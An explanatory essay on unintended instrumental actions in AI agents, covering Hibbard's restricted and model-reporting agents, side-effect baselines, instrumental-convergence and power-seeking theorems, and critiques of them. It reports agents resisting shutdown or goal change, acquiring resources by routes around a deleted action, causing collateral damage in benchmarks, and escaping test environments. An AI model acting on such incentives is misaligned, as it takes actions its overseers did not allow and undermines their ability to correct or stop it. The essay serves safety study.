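# Unintended instrumental actions in AI agents with restricted action sets

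## Agents, action sets and side effects

An unintended instrumental action is a step that an artificial agent takes because it makes the agent's goal easier to reach, but that the agent's builders did not intend. An agent, in this literature, is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose goal is to compute digits of pi. It may start acquiring computers, which nobody asked it to do, because more computers let it compute more digits. Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro both argued that a wide range of goals would lead a capable AI to protect its own existence, remove threats and gather computing resources.

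The term "unintended instrumental actions" comes from Bill Hibbard's *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012). Hibbard also proposed an early remedy, which was to build an agent that can do very little and prove that it will do nothing else. Whether such a proof applies to the physical machine as well as its mathematical model depends on how the actions in the agent's formal description differ from the effects its outputs can have.

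### The agent-environment loop

At each time step, the agent sends one action to its environment, which is everything outside the agent, and receives one observation back. Before acting, it uses an environment model, its description of how the world responds to actions, to estimate how well things would go after each available action. It then takes the action with the highest estimate.

Hibbard's version needs only a few symbols. A is the finite set of actions that the agent can choose from, its action set, and O is the finite set of observations that it can receive. A history h is the record of everything so far: action, observation, action, observation. The utility function u gives every history a score between 0 and 1. The discount γ, also between 0 and 1, shrinks later scores, so that a score two steps ahead counts for γ² of its face value. Finally, ρ(o | ha) is the probability, according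 to the environment model, that the agent will observe o if it takes action a after history h. The value v of a history, and the agent's choice π, are then:

v(h) = u(h) + γ · max over a in A of v(ha)

v(ha) = sum over o in O of ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

π(h) = the action a in A with the highest v(ha)

In words, a history is worth its present score plus the discounted worth of the best next action. An action is worth the probability-weighted average of the histories that may follow it. The agent takes the action that is worth most. The first two lines refer to each other, so the calculation covers every later step. An action that earns no immediate score can still be worth the most because of the histories it leads to. An instrumental action is one the agent chooses for that reason.

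Omohundro wrote of "basic AI drives" and Bostrom of "instrumental goals". Hibbard objects to both names because the three lines above contain only a utility function, an environment model and a choice of actions. The utility function is the agent's entire motivation, so there are no drives or extra goals. He answers the reply that drives might exist in some other framework by citing John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that a utility function can express any set of preferences that obeys some basic axioms of probability. An agent that does not maximise its expected utility serves those preferences less well. This is a good argument about ideal agents, but it does not rule out that somebody will build a worse one, with habits that its utility function would not justify.

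Still, the vocabulary has a practical use. In his later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard points out that an agent will spy on people, lie to them or manipulate them only if doing so raises its utility. A designer who wants to prevent the lie therefore has to change what the agent values, what it predicts or what it can do. Hibbard also admits that the framework assumes the utility function stays constant, so it is poorly suited to analysing an action that would alter the function.

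### The puzzle and the computer

Suppose an agent solves a puzzle with probability 0.5 in each time step, scoring 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise. Its only alternative is to spend a step obtaining a faster computer. That step produces no solution, but it raises the probability of success to 0.9 in every later step. For now, rewards are not discounted.

With ten steps left, starting work immediately yields 10 × 0.5 = 5 expected solutions. Obtaining the computer first yields 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, so the agent obtains the computer. With one step left, the agent gains nothing by obtaining the computer, because no step remains in which to use it. The last column of the table is for a variant explained below.

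| Steps left | Work at once | Obtain computer first | Send one message first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The utility function is the same in every row, but the agent goes for the computer only in the top two. This illustrates Hibbard's point, since an agent with a standing drive to collect computers would go for the computer in the bottom rows too. Discounting has a similar effect to a short deadline. With ten steps left, obtaining the computer is the better choice only if γ exceeds roughly 0.56.

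Suppose the designer never wanted the agent to acquire a computer and deletes "obtain computer" from the action set. The agent can still get one through "send a message", an action that looks harmless, by writing to someone who hands out computers and says yes half the time. After one message, the agent has nine steps left and an average success rate of 0.7 (half of 0.9 plus half of 0.5), which gives 6.3 expected solutions, compared with 5 if it doesn't ask. If the agent can see that the request failed and may ask again, the best plan gives about 7.2.

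The detour depends on the agent's environment model. An agent whose model contains no link between messages and computers has no reason to write to anybody for that purpose. A designer who writes the model by hand could leave the link out. Hibbard is concerned with systems too complex for a hand-written model, which have to learn their models from experience and may well learn what messages can do.

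### The list and the path

The action set is the list of actions in a description of the agent. The action channel is the actual path, in software or hardware, by which the agent's outputs reach the world. In the puzzle example, the designer shortened the list, but the agent's outputs still reached a person who had computers to give away.

A short list of available actions is weak evidence that an agent's effects will be small. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an influential survey of how machine-learning systems might cause accidents, describes an agent that can either press or not press a button that cuts the electricity to a million houses. The paper uses this example to argue against a proposal to limit an agent's "empowerment", a measure of how precisely its actions control its surroundings. Because the agent has only two actions, the button gives it at most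 one bit of empowerment, however large the effect on the houses. The measure can also overstate impact. If someone writes down everything an agent does, its empowerment is at the maximum even though its impact may be tiny. To find out what an agent can bring about, a designer has to trace the consequences of its actions.

### Side effects and baselines

A side effect is a change in the world that the task did not require, whether or not the agent had a reason to cause it. Side effects and instrumental actions can each occur without the other. In another example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water that stands in its path. Breaking the vase is a side effect but not an instrumental action, because only the short path helps the robot. Conversely, a puzzle-solving agent that uses a step to read a manual acts instrumentally but causes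 no side effect, because it leaves the room unchanged.

A side effect is often also the means by which an agent completes its task. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to append one file to another with a script that people could run repeatedly without merging the same content twice. The agent's solution emptied the source file after the merge. Nobody had asked it to change that file, but emptying it ensured that a second run would add nothing. On the benchmark's 150 tasks, current frontier agents completed 95% on average, but only 37% without the particular harm that each task was built to provoke. The benchmark includes only tasks on which some other agent had already caused that harm, so the 37% does not estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary work.

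In automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change to the state of the world that results from executing a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The formal version treats the world as a set of facts, and a side effect occurs when a fact's truth differs before and after the plan and the goal did not specify that change. Read literally, this definition includes changes the task requires, so a robot whose goal is just "an omelette exists" causes a side effect when it breaks the eggs. Krakovna's essay on measuring side effects, *AI Safety* (2018), counts only disruptions that are unnecessary for the objective. Under that definition, breaking the eggs is not a side effect, but needlessly breaking a vase is.

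On either reading, "no side effects" has no clear meaning without a baseline to compare the outcome with. Klassen and colleagues use the initial state. This works in classical planning, which assumes that only the agent's actions change the world. Classical planning also assumes that the agent's model of the world is correct. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) drop this second assumption and redefine a side effect as a change in the real world. If the model fails to predict such a change, or lacks the vocabulary to represent it, a planner that counts side effects inside the model will miss it.

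Outside classical planning, the environment can change without the agent acting. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) tested several baselines on simulated agents in small grid worlds, penalizing the agent for departing from each baseline. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry diner. When the baseline was the starting state, the eaten dish counted as an irreversible change, so the agent took the sushi off the belt to prevent the meal.

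Another option is to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at all. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a vase on a conveyor belt, which would break if it reached the end, and a reward for rescuing it. The agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. A third option compares each action only with doing nothing at that same step. This removed both of these incentives, provided that the calculation also includes damage that comes later.

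"Doing nothing" is hard to define. Amodei and colleagues observe that a robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box is hardly being passive. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) uses as its baseline a world in which the AI was never successfully switched on. But everything an AI does or omits changes something, down to the arrangement of particles. One of the paper's solutions is to compare the worlds with and without the AI running only on a very large set of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

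A more modest option for agents that handle email and calendars is to list the permitted changes in advance. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 language models on 201 office tasks, each with an explicit list of the changes the user had authorised. Any other change counted as collateral damage, which occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Much of this damage came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question. On those tasks, any change was a violation and the goal automatically counted as met. On the remaining 156 tasks, collateral damage occurred in 4.1% of successful runs. Listing permitted changes avoids the puzzle about doing nothing, but somebody has to write a list for every task, and the method doesn't measure severity, so a stray comment on a support ticket counts the same as a disaster.

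### Guarding against unintended actions

Designers have three broad ways to guard against unintended instrumental actions. They can penalise the agent's impact on the world, give it better values, or restrict its action channel.

An impact penalty lowers an agent's score according to how far its actions move the world from a baseline. Relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues' measure, penalizes the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in *Conservative Agency* (2019), penalizes the total change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to gains in power, such as the puzzle-solver's new computer. The two teams first tested these methods in small grid worlds, and Schimpf and Fluri object in *Open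 Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that both, as they stand, assume an agent can observe the complete state of its environment.

Hibbard argues that a utility function that increases with human health and well-being will not motivate instrumental actions that reduce them. But people cannot write down their values accurately, and he expects that only a powerful AI could learn them from observation. Someone would then have to build that AI safely before the values were available.

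That circularity led Hibbard to restrict the agent's actions and to propose a first-stage agent whose only action is to report what it has learned. With a restricted channel, the designer doesn't have to define impact or human values, but does have to account for everything the remaining actions can cause. In the puzzle example, this includes the message's effect on the person who reads it.

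## Why instrumental actions arise and why designers miss them

The argument that many different goals favour the same steps comes from Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Both held that someone who knew nothing about a capable agent's goal could still predict some of the steps it would take. If they are right, changing the goal will often leave the unintended instrumental actions in place.

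### Different goals, similar steps

Suppose the pi agent scores one point for every digit it computes. It can't score if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal to computing the square root of two, because it judges the change by its current goal, and it would stop producing digits of pi. The same reasoning applies to an agent that scores points for paperclips or chess wins. Bostrom lists five aims of this kind: self-preservation, an unchanged goal, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He called the claim that a wide range of goals favours them "instrumental convergence". In *Superintelligence* (2014), he adds that the pi agent would often have a reason to eliminate people, because they might threaten it and their bodies are physical resources.

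Later writers added another instrumental goal, keeping one's options open. Bill Hibbard had built a small example decades earlier, a 1980 Othello program that he describes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. Othello is a board game in which the player with more discs at the end wins. The program rated each position by a weighted sum of several features and learned the weights from play. It improved greatly when Hibbard added another feature, the number of moves open to the program minus the number open to its opponent. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves.

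The program gave weight to having more moves in Othello because it led to wins later, not because it wins the game in itself, which makes this a good example of instrumental value. It is a weaker example of an agent surprising its designer, because Hibbard supplied the feature himself and was happy with the result. Othello is also zero-sum, so the program's success doesn't show that an agent without a rival would restrict anyone's choices.

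### Two outcomes against one

A small calculation shows why keeping options open might matter to an agent whose values are unknown. Suppose the agent can go left, which leads to outcome X, or right, which lets it choose between Y and Z. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's values treats the values of X, Y and Z as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome then has a 1/3 chance of being the best, and going right gives access to two of the three, so it is the better action with probability 2/3.

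The result changes quickly with the assumptions. The table uses values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Change to the example | Probability that Right is better |
|---|---|
| None | 2/3 |
| Ten outcomes behind Right instead of two | 10/11 |
| A coin, not the agent, picks Y or Z | 1/2 |
| Right costs 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Right costs 0.17 | 0.50 |
| The agent always values Y and Z alike | 1/2 |
| Left offers a choice of three variants of X, each with its own value | 2/5 |

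The 2/3 figure depends on the agent controlling the later choice and giving up almost nothing to make it, and on how the observer divides the future into separate outcomes. Most of the dispute over instrumental convergence is about whether those conditions hold for real agents.

### Theorems about resources and power

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns Omohundro's argument into a mathematical model. The model divides the universe into regions. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and acts in each one. The resources in a region determine which actions the agent can take there, and those actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows a plan with the highest total score.

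Their theorems start with a region the agent is indifferent to, meaning that all the region's final states score the same. They call a plan for that region a "cheap lunch" if it never loses resources and at some point produces extra ones. If the agent can carry out a cheap lunch alongside an optimal plan for everywhere else, at least one optimal plan extracts resources from the region. If those resources also allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them, every optimal plan does. The final theorem covers an agent that does care about the region. If the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference the region's state can make to the total score, every optimal plan still extracts resources from the region.

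The paper illustrates this with a toy "Bit Universe", where each region is a row of cells that show 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose region A has weight 1 and contains a single 1, while region B has weight 3 and contains a single 0. The agent burns the cell in A, losing one point, and uses the energy to flip the cell in B, gaining three. If there is also a region C, with weight 2 and a single 0, the agent burns that 0 instead, because doing so loses no points, and A keeps its 1. Whether the agent burns the 1 in A therefore depends on what is available in other regions.

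Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer critics who expected capable agents to trade with people or ignore them. In the model, an agent trades only while trade yields more than taking. It has no reason to skip a region just because richer ones exist, since it can take from both. But the agent in the model finds the best plan without effort and isn't part of the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their results may be little help in predicting which plans a program with limited computing power would find.

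Alexander Turner, who had worked on attainable utility preservation, and colleagues took a different approach in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their agent moves through a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there onwards:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward in the current state s, V(s) is the discounted total reward the best policy would collect starting from s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward the agent gets just for being in s. The fraction in front keeps the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

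Turner and colleagues define "most" by taking any assignment of rewards to states and counting all the ways of swapping the rewards around. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for X, Y and Z, there are six assignments, and four of them put the 3 behind Right. The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the possible futures behind one action include a relabelled copy of the futures behind the other, the action with more futures is optimal under at least as many swaps as the other. Modellers usually represent shutdown as one state that the agent never leaves, so it has very few possible futures. For most rewards in this sense, an optimal agent therefore avoids shutdown. They also conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they didn't prove this.

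### From incentive to behaviour

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that these results fall well short of predicting a catastrophe. He separates three claims that people often conflate: that some things would help with a wide range of goals, that many agents will pursue those things, and that many agents will pursue them so hard that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. On his reading, Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a result about trade-offs between regions, and Turner and colleagues prove one about keeping options open, but neither establishes the third claim.

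He also objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent. In the Bit Universe, designers set the weights, and they could give a very high weight to the region where people live. The agent would then bring resources into that region instead of stripping it. This is a fair point, but the agent would still fill the region with 1s, whether or not its inhabitants wanted them. The designers would still have the difficult task of describing a state of the region that people would like, which the theorem doesn't cover.

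Thorstad's best objection is an example he calls Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep in various ways and from which it can never return. Because Dreamland contains so many possible futures, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If this prediction is sound, designers have an easy way to make an agent retire. If it isn't, presumably because a sensible agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally, then counting states was also a poor guide to shutdown. The last row of the table above shows the same effect, since splitting X into three variants makes Left the favourite. An observer can learn little from counting outcomes without knowing which ones the agent treats as different.

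Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds it odd to imagine an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why that would be wrong. He uses this to answer the informal argument that training will produce badly misaligned goals. He asked GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is some evidence that a crudely stated goal need not lead to crude behaviour. But it is an answer to a hypothetical question in a chat, and agents with real tools, such as those that left their test environments in 2026, are a better test.

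Thorstad raises strong objections to the conclusion that AI agents will disempower humans, but an unintended instrumental action can be much smaller. The puzzle-solving agent that obtains a faster computer threatens nobody, yet its designer didn't want it to obtain one. To worry about such an agent, a designer needs only to know its goal and see that some unwanted step would serve it. Thorstad doesn't deny that agents take such steps, and he calls the claim that they will sometimes move resources from one region to another "neither surprising nor threatening".

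### What follows from random desires

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper published as *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow models ignorance about an agent's goals by imagining that its desires are drawn at random. He gives each complete way the world could turn out a random value, independent of the others and with the same average. He then asks which choices those desires would make rational.

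For any two options in a one-off decision, the random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. Biases appear once there are more options or later choices, and Gallow finds three:

- The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with many possible results has an expected value that averages over all of them, so it rarely comes out at the very top.
- In many simple decisions, the agent is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose it can keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that commits it to one prize. If all the values come from the same distribution, this is the Left and Right example again, and keeping them wins with probability 2/3.
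- The agent is more likely to choose acts that offer more choices later. If it can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, the best of the ten is behind waiting with probability 9/10.

The rest of Bostrom's list (survival, better cognition, technology and resources) doesn't follow. Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that keeping options open can conflict with survival. The agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Pulling the trigger leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is biased towards it. Gallow also stresses that such a bias is small. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still very unlikely to say either.

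A commenter on Gallow's draft replied that the first result compares complete plans, whereas the question is about first steps. For example, suppose an agent can change a number by 0.01 per step, or spend one step on technology and then change it by 0.1 per step. With ten steps, it can move the number by 0.1 without technology and by 0.9 with it. Whether the agent wants the number high or low, it should get the technology first. But if the only choices are "technology, then up" and "up every time", agents with these opposite goals disagree, because the one that wants the number low prefers the smaller rise. Across agents with different goals, any two plans can therefore be preferred equally often, even though nearly every best plan starts with the same step.

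Each side's conclusion follows from its own assumptions. In the number example, the agent values similar outcomes similarly, so a longer reach is useful. Under Gallow's assumptions, 0.89 might be wonderful and 0.90 terrible, and technology helps only if it increases the number of outcomes the agent can choose from. The goals designers assign look more like the number example. More digits of pi are better than fewer, and so are more sales or more solved puzzles. Gallow's result is a good reason to distrust claims about "almost all possible goals", but a weaker reason not to worry about an agent with a known, open-ended goal. Some ordinary goals do avoid the problem. Gallow gives the example of an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, which would waste time if it stopped to gather resources.

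Later work has narrowed the claim. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models an agent that maximises expected utility in finite decision trees, without assuming what it values. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but also proves that neither power nor any other such goal can rank all of an agent's options. In many situations, an observer who doesn't know the agent's final goals can't tell which option gives it more power, and so can't use convergence to predict its choice. Tarsney expects better predictions for an agent close to absolute power. This is plausible because an agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as one with fewer possibilities, whatever it valued.

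*The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent, whatever its goal. The paper derives the direction of this incentive without drawing goals at random, which avoids part of Gallow's critique. However, it concedes that the direction of an incentive, without its magnitude, is not enough to predict what an agent will do. In the Left and Right example, the magnitude determines whether a loss of 0.17 cancels the advantage.

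Philosophers also disagree about the concepts involved. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges even the item that Gallow accepts, goal preservation, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. If a program is defined as simply picking the action with the highest expected utility, then promoting its goal means raising expected utility, and it will resist a change of goal whenever it predicts that the change would lower its present score, whether or not it counts as rational.

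### Why designers fail to anticipate the steps

A designer may accept that an agent has some incentive to gain resources and still have no idea how it will try. One reason is the number of possible actions. Even an agent that can send only one message of 50 characters, using only lower-case letters and spaces, has about 4 × 10⁷¹ messages to choose from. Without examining them all, a good search can reach options that the designers never considered, and it ranks them by expected score, however strange they would seem to people. Thorstad cites a system whose designers wanted it to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's top, and it learned to stand the red block on its end.

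Hibbard concludes that unintended instrumental actions are too numerous, complex and subtle for anyone to list and block individually. He names sixteen things that people do for instrumental reasons, including keeping secrets, being loved and confusing others with complexity. The last is easy to overlook. An organisation that is good at processing financial information can gain an advantage by making finance more complicated, and a capable AI might do the same to the people around it.

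The agent's environment model can also be too complex for a person to follow. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard contrasts Google's self-driving car of 2014 with an imaginary AI that runs everyone's electronic companion. Engineers designed most of the car's model, which covered roads, signs and pedestrians and could not represent a plan to manipulate people. The imaginary AI learns its model from billions of conversations and can predict how an idea will spread from friend to friend. Its owner can't check that model, so he gives up and tells the AI to maximise profits. This is a thought experiment, and researchers have since made some progress in interpreting learned models. But Thorstad, who is sceptical of the wider argument, agrees that even current systems are still hard to interpret.

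Blocking a bad action helps less than it seems to, because the agent moves on to the next best one. Suppose the intended way of working is worth 5 points and three unwanted routes are worth 10, 9.8 and 9.5. Blocking the 10-point route lowers the agent's score by only 0.2 points, because it can take the 9.8-point route instead. To make the agent work as intended, the designer has to block every unwanted route worth more than 5 points, including any that nobody has thought of. The agent whose designer removed "obtain computer" from its action set switched routes in this way when it wrote to someone for a computer.

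Thorstad suggests filtering by consequences instead. The agent would estimate the probability that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, then ignore any act whose probability is below a threshold. This improves on a list of forbidden actions because it covers routes that nobody listed. But the filter works only as well as the estimate, and an agent that searches widely for high-scoring acts will also find acts that pass only because the estimate is wrong. A filter for catastrophes would also let through the small unwanted actions, such as obtaining the computer.

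A harmless-looking output can become part of an optimising process even if the system that produced it has no goal of its own. The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* imagines a language model that only answers questions and keeps no memory between them. A user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model replies with a short script that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code. The script is a good answer to the question and also a simple agent, although the model has no plan to become one. The user doesn't run the script. If told that it may not call itself, the model suggests getting another model to write the code.

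The essay then describes how the script might grow into a mass of programs that improve one another and eventually kill everyone. This would require a long series of things to go right, and the essay says that the code might crash. The script as printed also misspells a variable name, so the ideas would never reach the step that turns them into code. The first part of the story is much more plausible. As Tarsney notes, developers already place language models inside larger systems that turn a user's objective into a plan and carry it out automatically. In such a system, the script might run without anyone reading it.

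### Foreseeing the kind and the form

A weak chess player facing a very strong program can't predict its next move but can predict that it will win. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this comparison to answer critics who have argued that a superintelligent system would be too unpredictable for anyone to say anything about its behaviour. Similarly, a designer might foresee that an agent will try to get more computing power without foreseeing that it will write a flattering message to the person who controls the computers.

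For some safeguards, a designer only needs to foresee the kind of action an agent might take. A designer who expects an agent to seek computing power can change the score so that extra power doesn't help, or keep the agent on a machine with no connection to others. To write a list of banned commands or a filter for suspicious messages, the designer must also foresee the specific form the action will take. Prediction is usually harder than in chess, where the program's goal, the rules and every legal move are known. If an agent has an unclear goal and a connection to the outside world, its designer may not foresee even the kind of action.

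### Is containment undecidable?

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that designers can't write a program that anticipates the actions of every possible agent. Their proof uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve it for all programs.

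No harm checker can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any harmless program T, we can write a new program that runs T and then, if T halts, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T halts, so checking it for harm would show whether T halts. A perfect harm checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

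The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, anyone can prove that a program which adds two numbers and stops will stop, despite the halting problem. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* avoids the general difficulty in a similar way, by describing agents and environments with finite sets and programs that always halt, on the grounds that the universe is finite. Someone with unlimited resources could then settle any statement about such an agent by checking every case.

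In practice, nobody has unlimited resources. A program with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Hibbard accepts that an agent with limited memory and time may fail to find a proof of a true statement. A usable proof has to exploit the program's structure, which is easier if the program is small and was written with the proof in mind. The general problem also returns if a restricted program can run arbitrary code it receives or writes, because a proof about the program then has to cover everything the code might do.

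However, a designer only needs a checker that approves a program when it finds a proof that the program is harmless and returns "don't know" otherwise. This checker will fail to approve some harmless programs, including many useful ones, but the designer can respond by building an agent simple enough to pass.

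## Hibbard's agent that only reports a model

Hibbard tried to build an agent simple enough to pass such a check. It watches people for a fixed period, works out which program best explains what it saw, and reports that program. He published the design in 2012 with a proof that the agent would take no unintended instrumental actions, and developed it further in his book.

### A chicken-and-egg problem

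Hibbard wanted AI to learn human values because people are bad at stating them. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* describes an experiment in which men looked at photos of two women's faces and picked the one they preferred. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photo, and many of the men readily gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

Hibbard saw a way around this in machine translation, where programs that followed expert linguists' rules translated poorly and programs that learned from large samples of real language did better. He expected that a statistical learner could similarly learn human values by observing people. But such a learner would itself be a powerful AI that needed those values, which he called a chicken-and-egg problem.

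Hibbard proposed an agent that learns and reports a model of its environment but doesn't use the model to choose actions. Its designers decide how long it observes, then use the reported model to give a second agent its values.

A model of how the world responds to actions has to be learned from examples of actions, but the reporting agent must not act. Hibbard therefore uses surrogates, which are many separate AI agents of about human level. Each surrogate talks with one person and doesn't communicate with the other surrogates. The reporting agent observes these conversations, along with people's interactions with one another and with physical objects, and records the surrogates' actions as the actions in its history.

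### Choosing the most probable program

A candidate model is a program q that takes in actions and produces observations, possibly at random. Given a history h, the agent reports the program λ(h) with the highest score:

λ(h) = the program q that maximises P(h | q) · ρ(q), where ρ(q) = 4^(−|q|)

P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h in response to the actions in h. The program q is |q| bits long, and its prior probability ρ(q) shrinks by a factor of four with every extra bit. By Bayes' theorem, the program with the highest score is the most probable one given the history h.

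Hibbard's example is a three-step history with the observations 1, 0 and 1. A program that produces 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. He doesn't say how long the program is, so the lengths in the table are only for illustration.

| Program | Length in bits | Probability of the history | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
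| Fair coin | 4 | 0.125 | 0.000488 |
| Biased coin, 80% 1s | 5 | 0.128 | 0.000125 |
| Lookup table listing 1, 0, 1 | 9 | 1 | 0.0000038 |

The lookup table reproduces the history exactly, but its score is about 33 times lower than the biased coin's because its four extra bits reduce it by a factor of 256. The fair coin has the highest score, since three observations are too few to make up for the extra bit needed to describe a bias. After ten observations, eight of them 1s, the biased coin scores higher than the fair coin, at 0.0000066 against 0.0000038.

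The prior uses 4^(−n) so that the probabilities of all programs add up to 1. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so with 2^(−n) the programs of each length would have a total probability of 1, and the total over all lengths would be infinite. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard instead uses 2^(−|q|) and keeps the total from exceeding 1 by choosing a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. If the lengths in the table stayed the same, the fair coin's advantage over the lookup table would then be a factor of 4 instead of 128.

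### Why the search ends

Hibbard's Proposition 1 states that the agent can find the best of infinitely many programs in a finite computation. The proof relies on the lookup table, which in the example has 9 bits and scores 4⁻⁹. No program can give the history a probability above 1, so a program of 10 bits or more scores at most 4⁻¹⁰, less than the table's score. The agent therefore has to try at most the 1,022 programs of 1 to 9 bits. Once it has found the fair-coin program, it can ignore any program longer than 5 bits.

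Each trial also has to end, so Hibbard allows only programs with finite memory, for which a computer can decide whether they halt. He suggests an ordinary programming language without recursion and with fixed-size arrays.

The search is finite but extremely slow. If a history's lookup table takes 100 bits, there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs to try, and a record of everyone's conversations would take far more bits than that. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls the procedure impractical for this reason.

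The winning program can also be wrong. If the coin in the example really is biased, the agent reports the wrong program after three observations. Hibbard shows that, for a certain class of environments, the reported program and the true one come to behave very similarly as the history grows. The class excludes environments that can settle permanently into more than one pattern, and the real world may well be one of these. He writes that, for a later version of his agent, any such convergence would be too slow to matter in practice.

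### The proof that it does nothing else

Proposition 2 states that the agent will report λ(h) accurately and take no other, unintended instrumental actions. "Accurately" here means that it reports the program with the highest score, which need not be the true one. Because Hibbard has removed the agent's explicit utility function and its choice of actions, he treats the score P(h | q) · ρ(q) as an implicit utility function and the report as an implicit action. The proof then runs as follows:

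1. The score depends only on the history h and the program q.
2. The history is complete before the agent computes and reports its answer.
3. Reporting a program therefore can't change the history, or the score that any program gets.
4. The only way for the agent to maximise its score is to find the best program and report it.
5. The history may contain enough information to predict what people will do with the report, but the agent makes no predictions, so it can't take those effects into account.

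Suppose program A scores 0.00012, and reporting it would lead the agent's owners to buy the agent a faster computer. Program B scores 0.00013, and reporting it would lead them to switch the agent off. The agent reports B because B scores higher and neither consequence is part of its calculation. An agent that wanted to compute digits of pi would have reason to report A, since it could compute more digits with a faster computer and none after being switched off.

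Steps 3 and 5 protect against different mistakes. If the agent had a predictor, it might foresee that its owners would switch it off, but B would still have the higher score. Hibbard admits that the result may seem obvious but says it was worth proving because unintended behaviours are so subtle. The proof is sound for the agent he defines, and it shows that this agent has no motive to do anything but report the best program.

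### No motive is weaker than no danger

Before giving his proof in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard writes that the agent "cannot pose any danger to humans", which is a stronger claim than the one he proves. An agent can cause harm without any motive to do so, and its report is an obvious way for that to happen. To capture everyone's values, the model has to predict how people respond to what others tell them. The Omniscience AI, Hibbard's imaginary AI that runs everyone's electronic companion, relies on such a model. A successful reporting agent would give a similar model to whoever receives its report.

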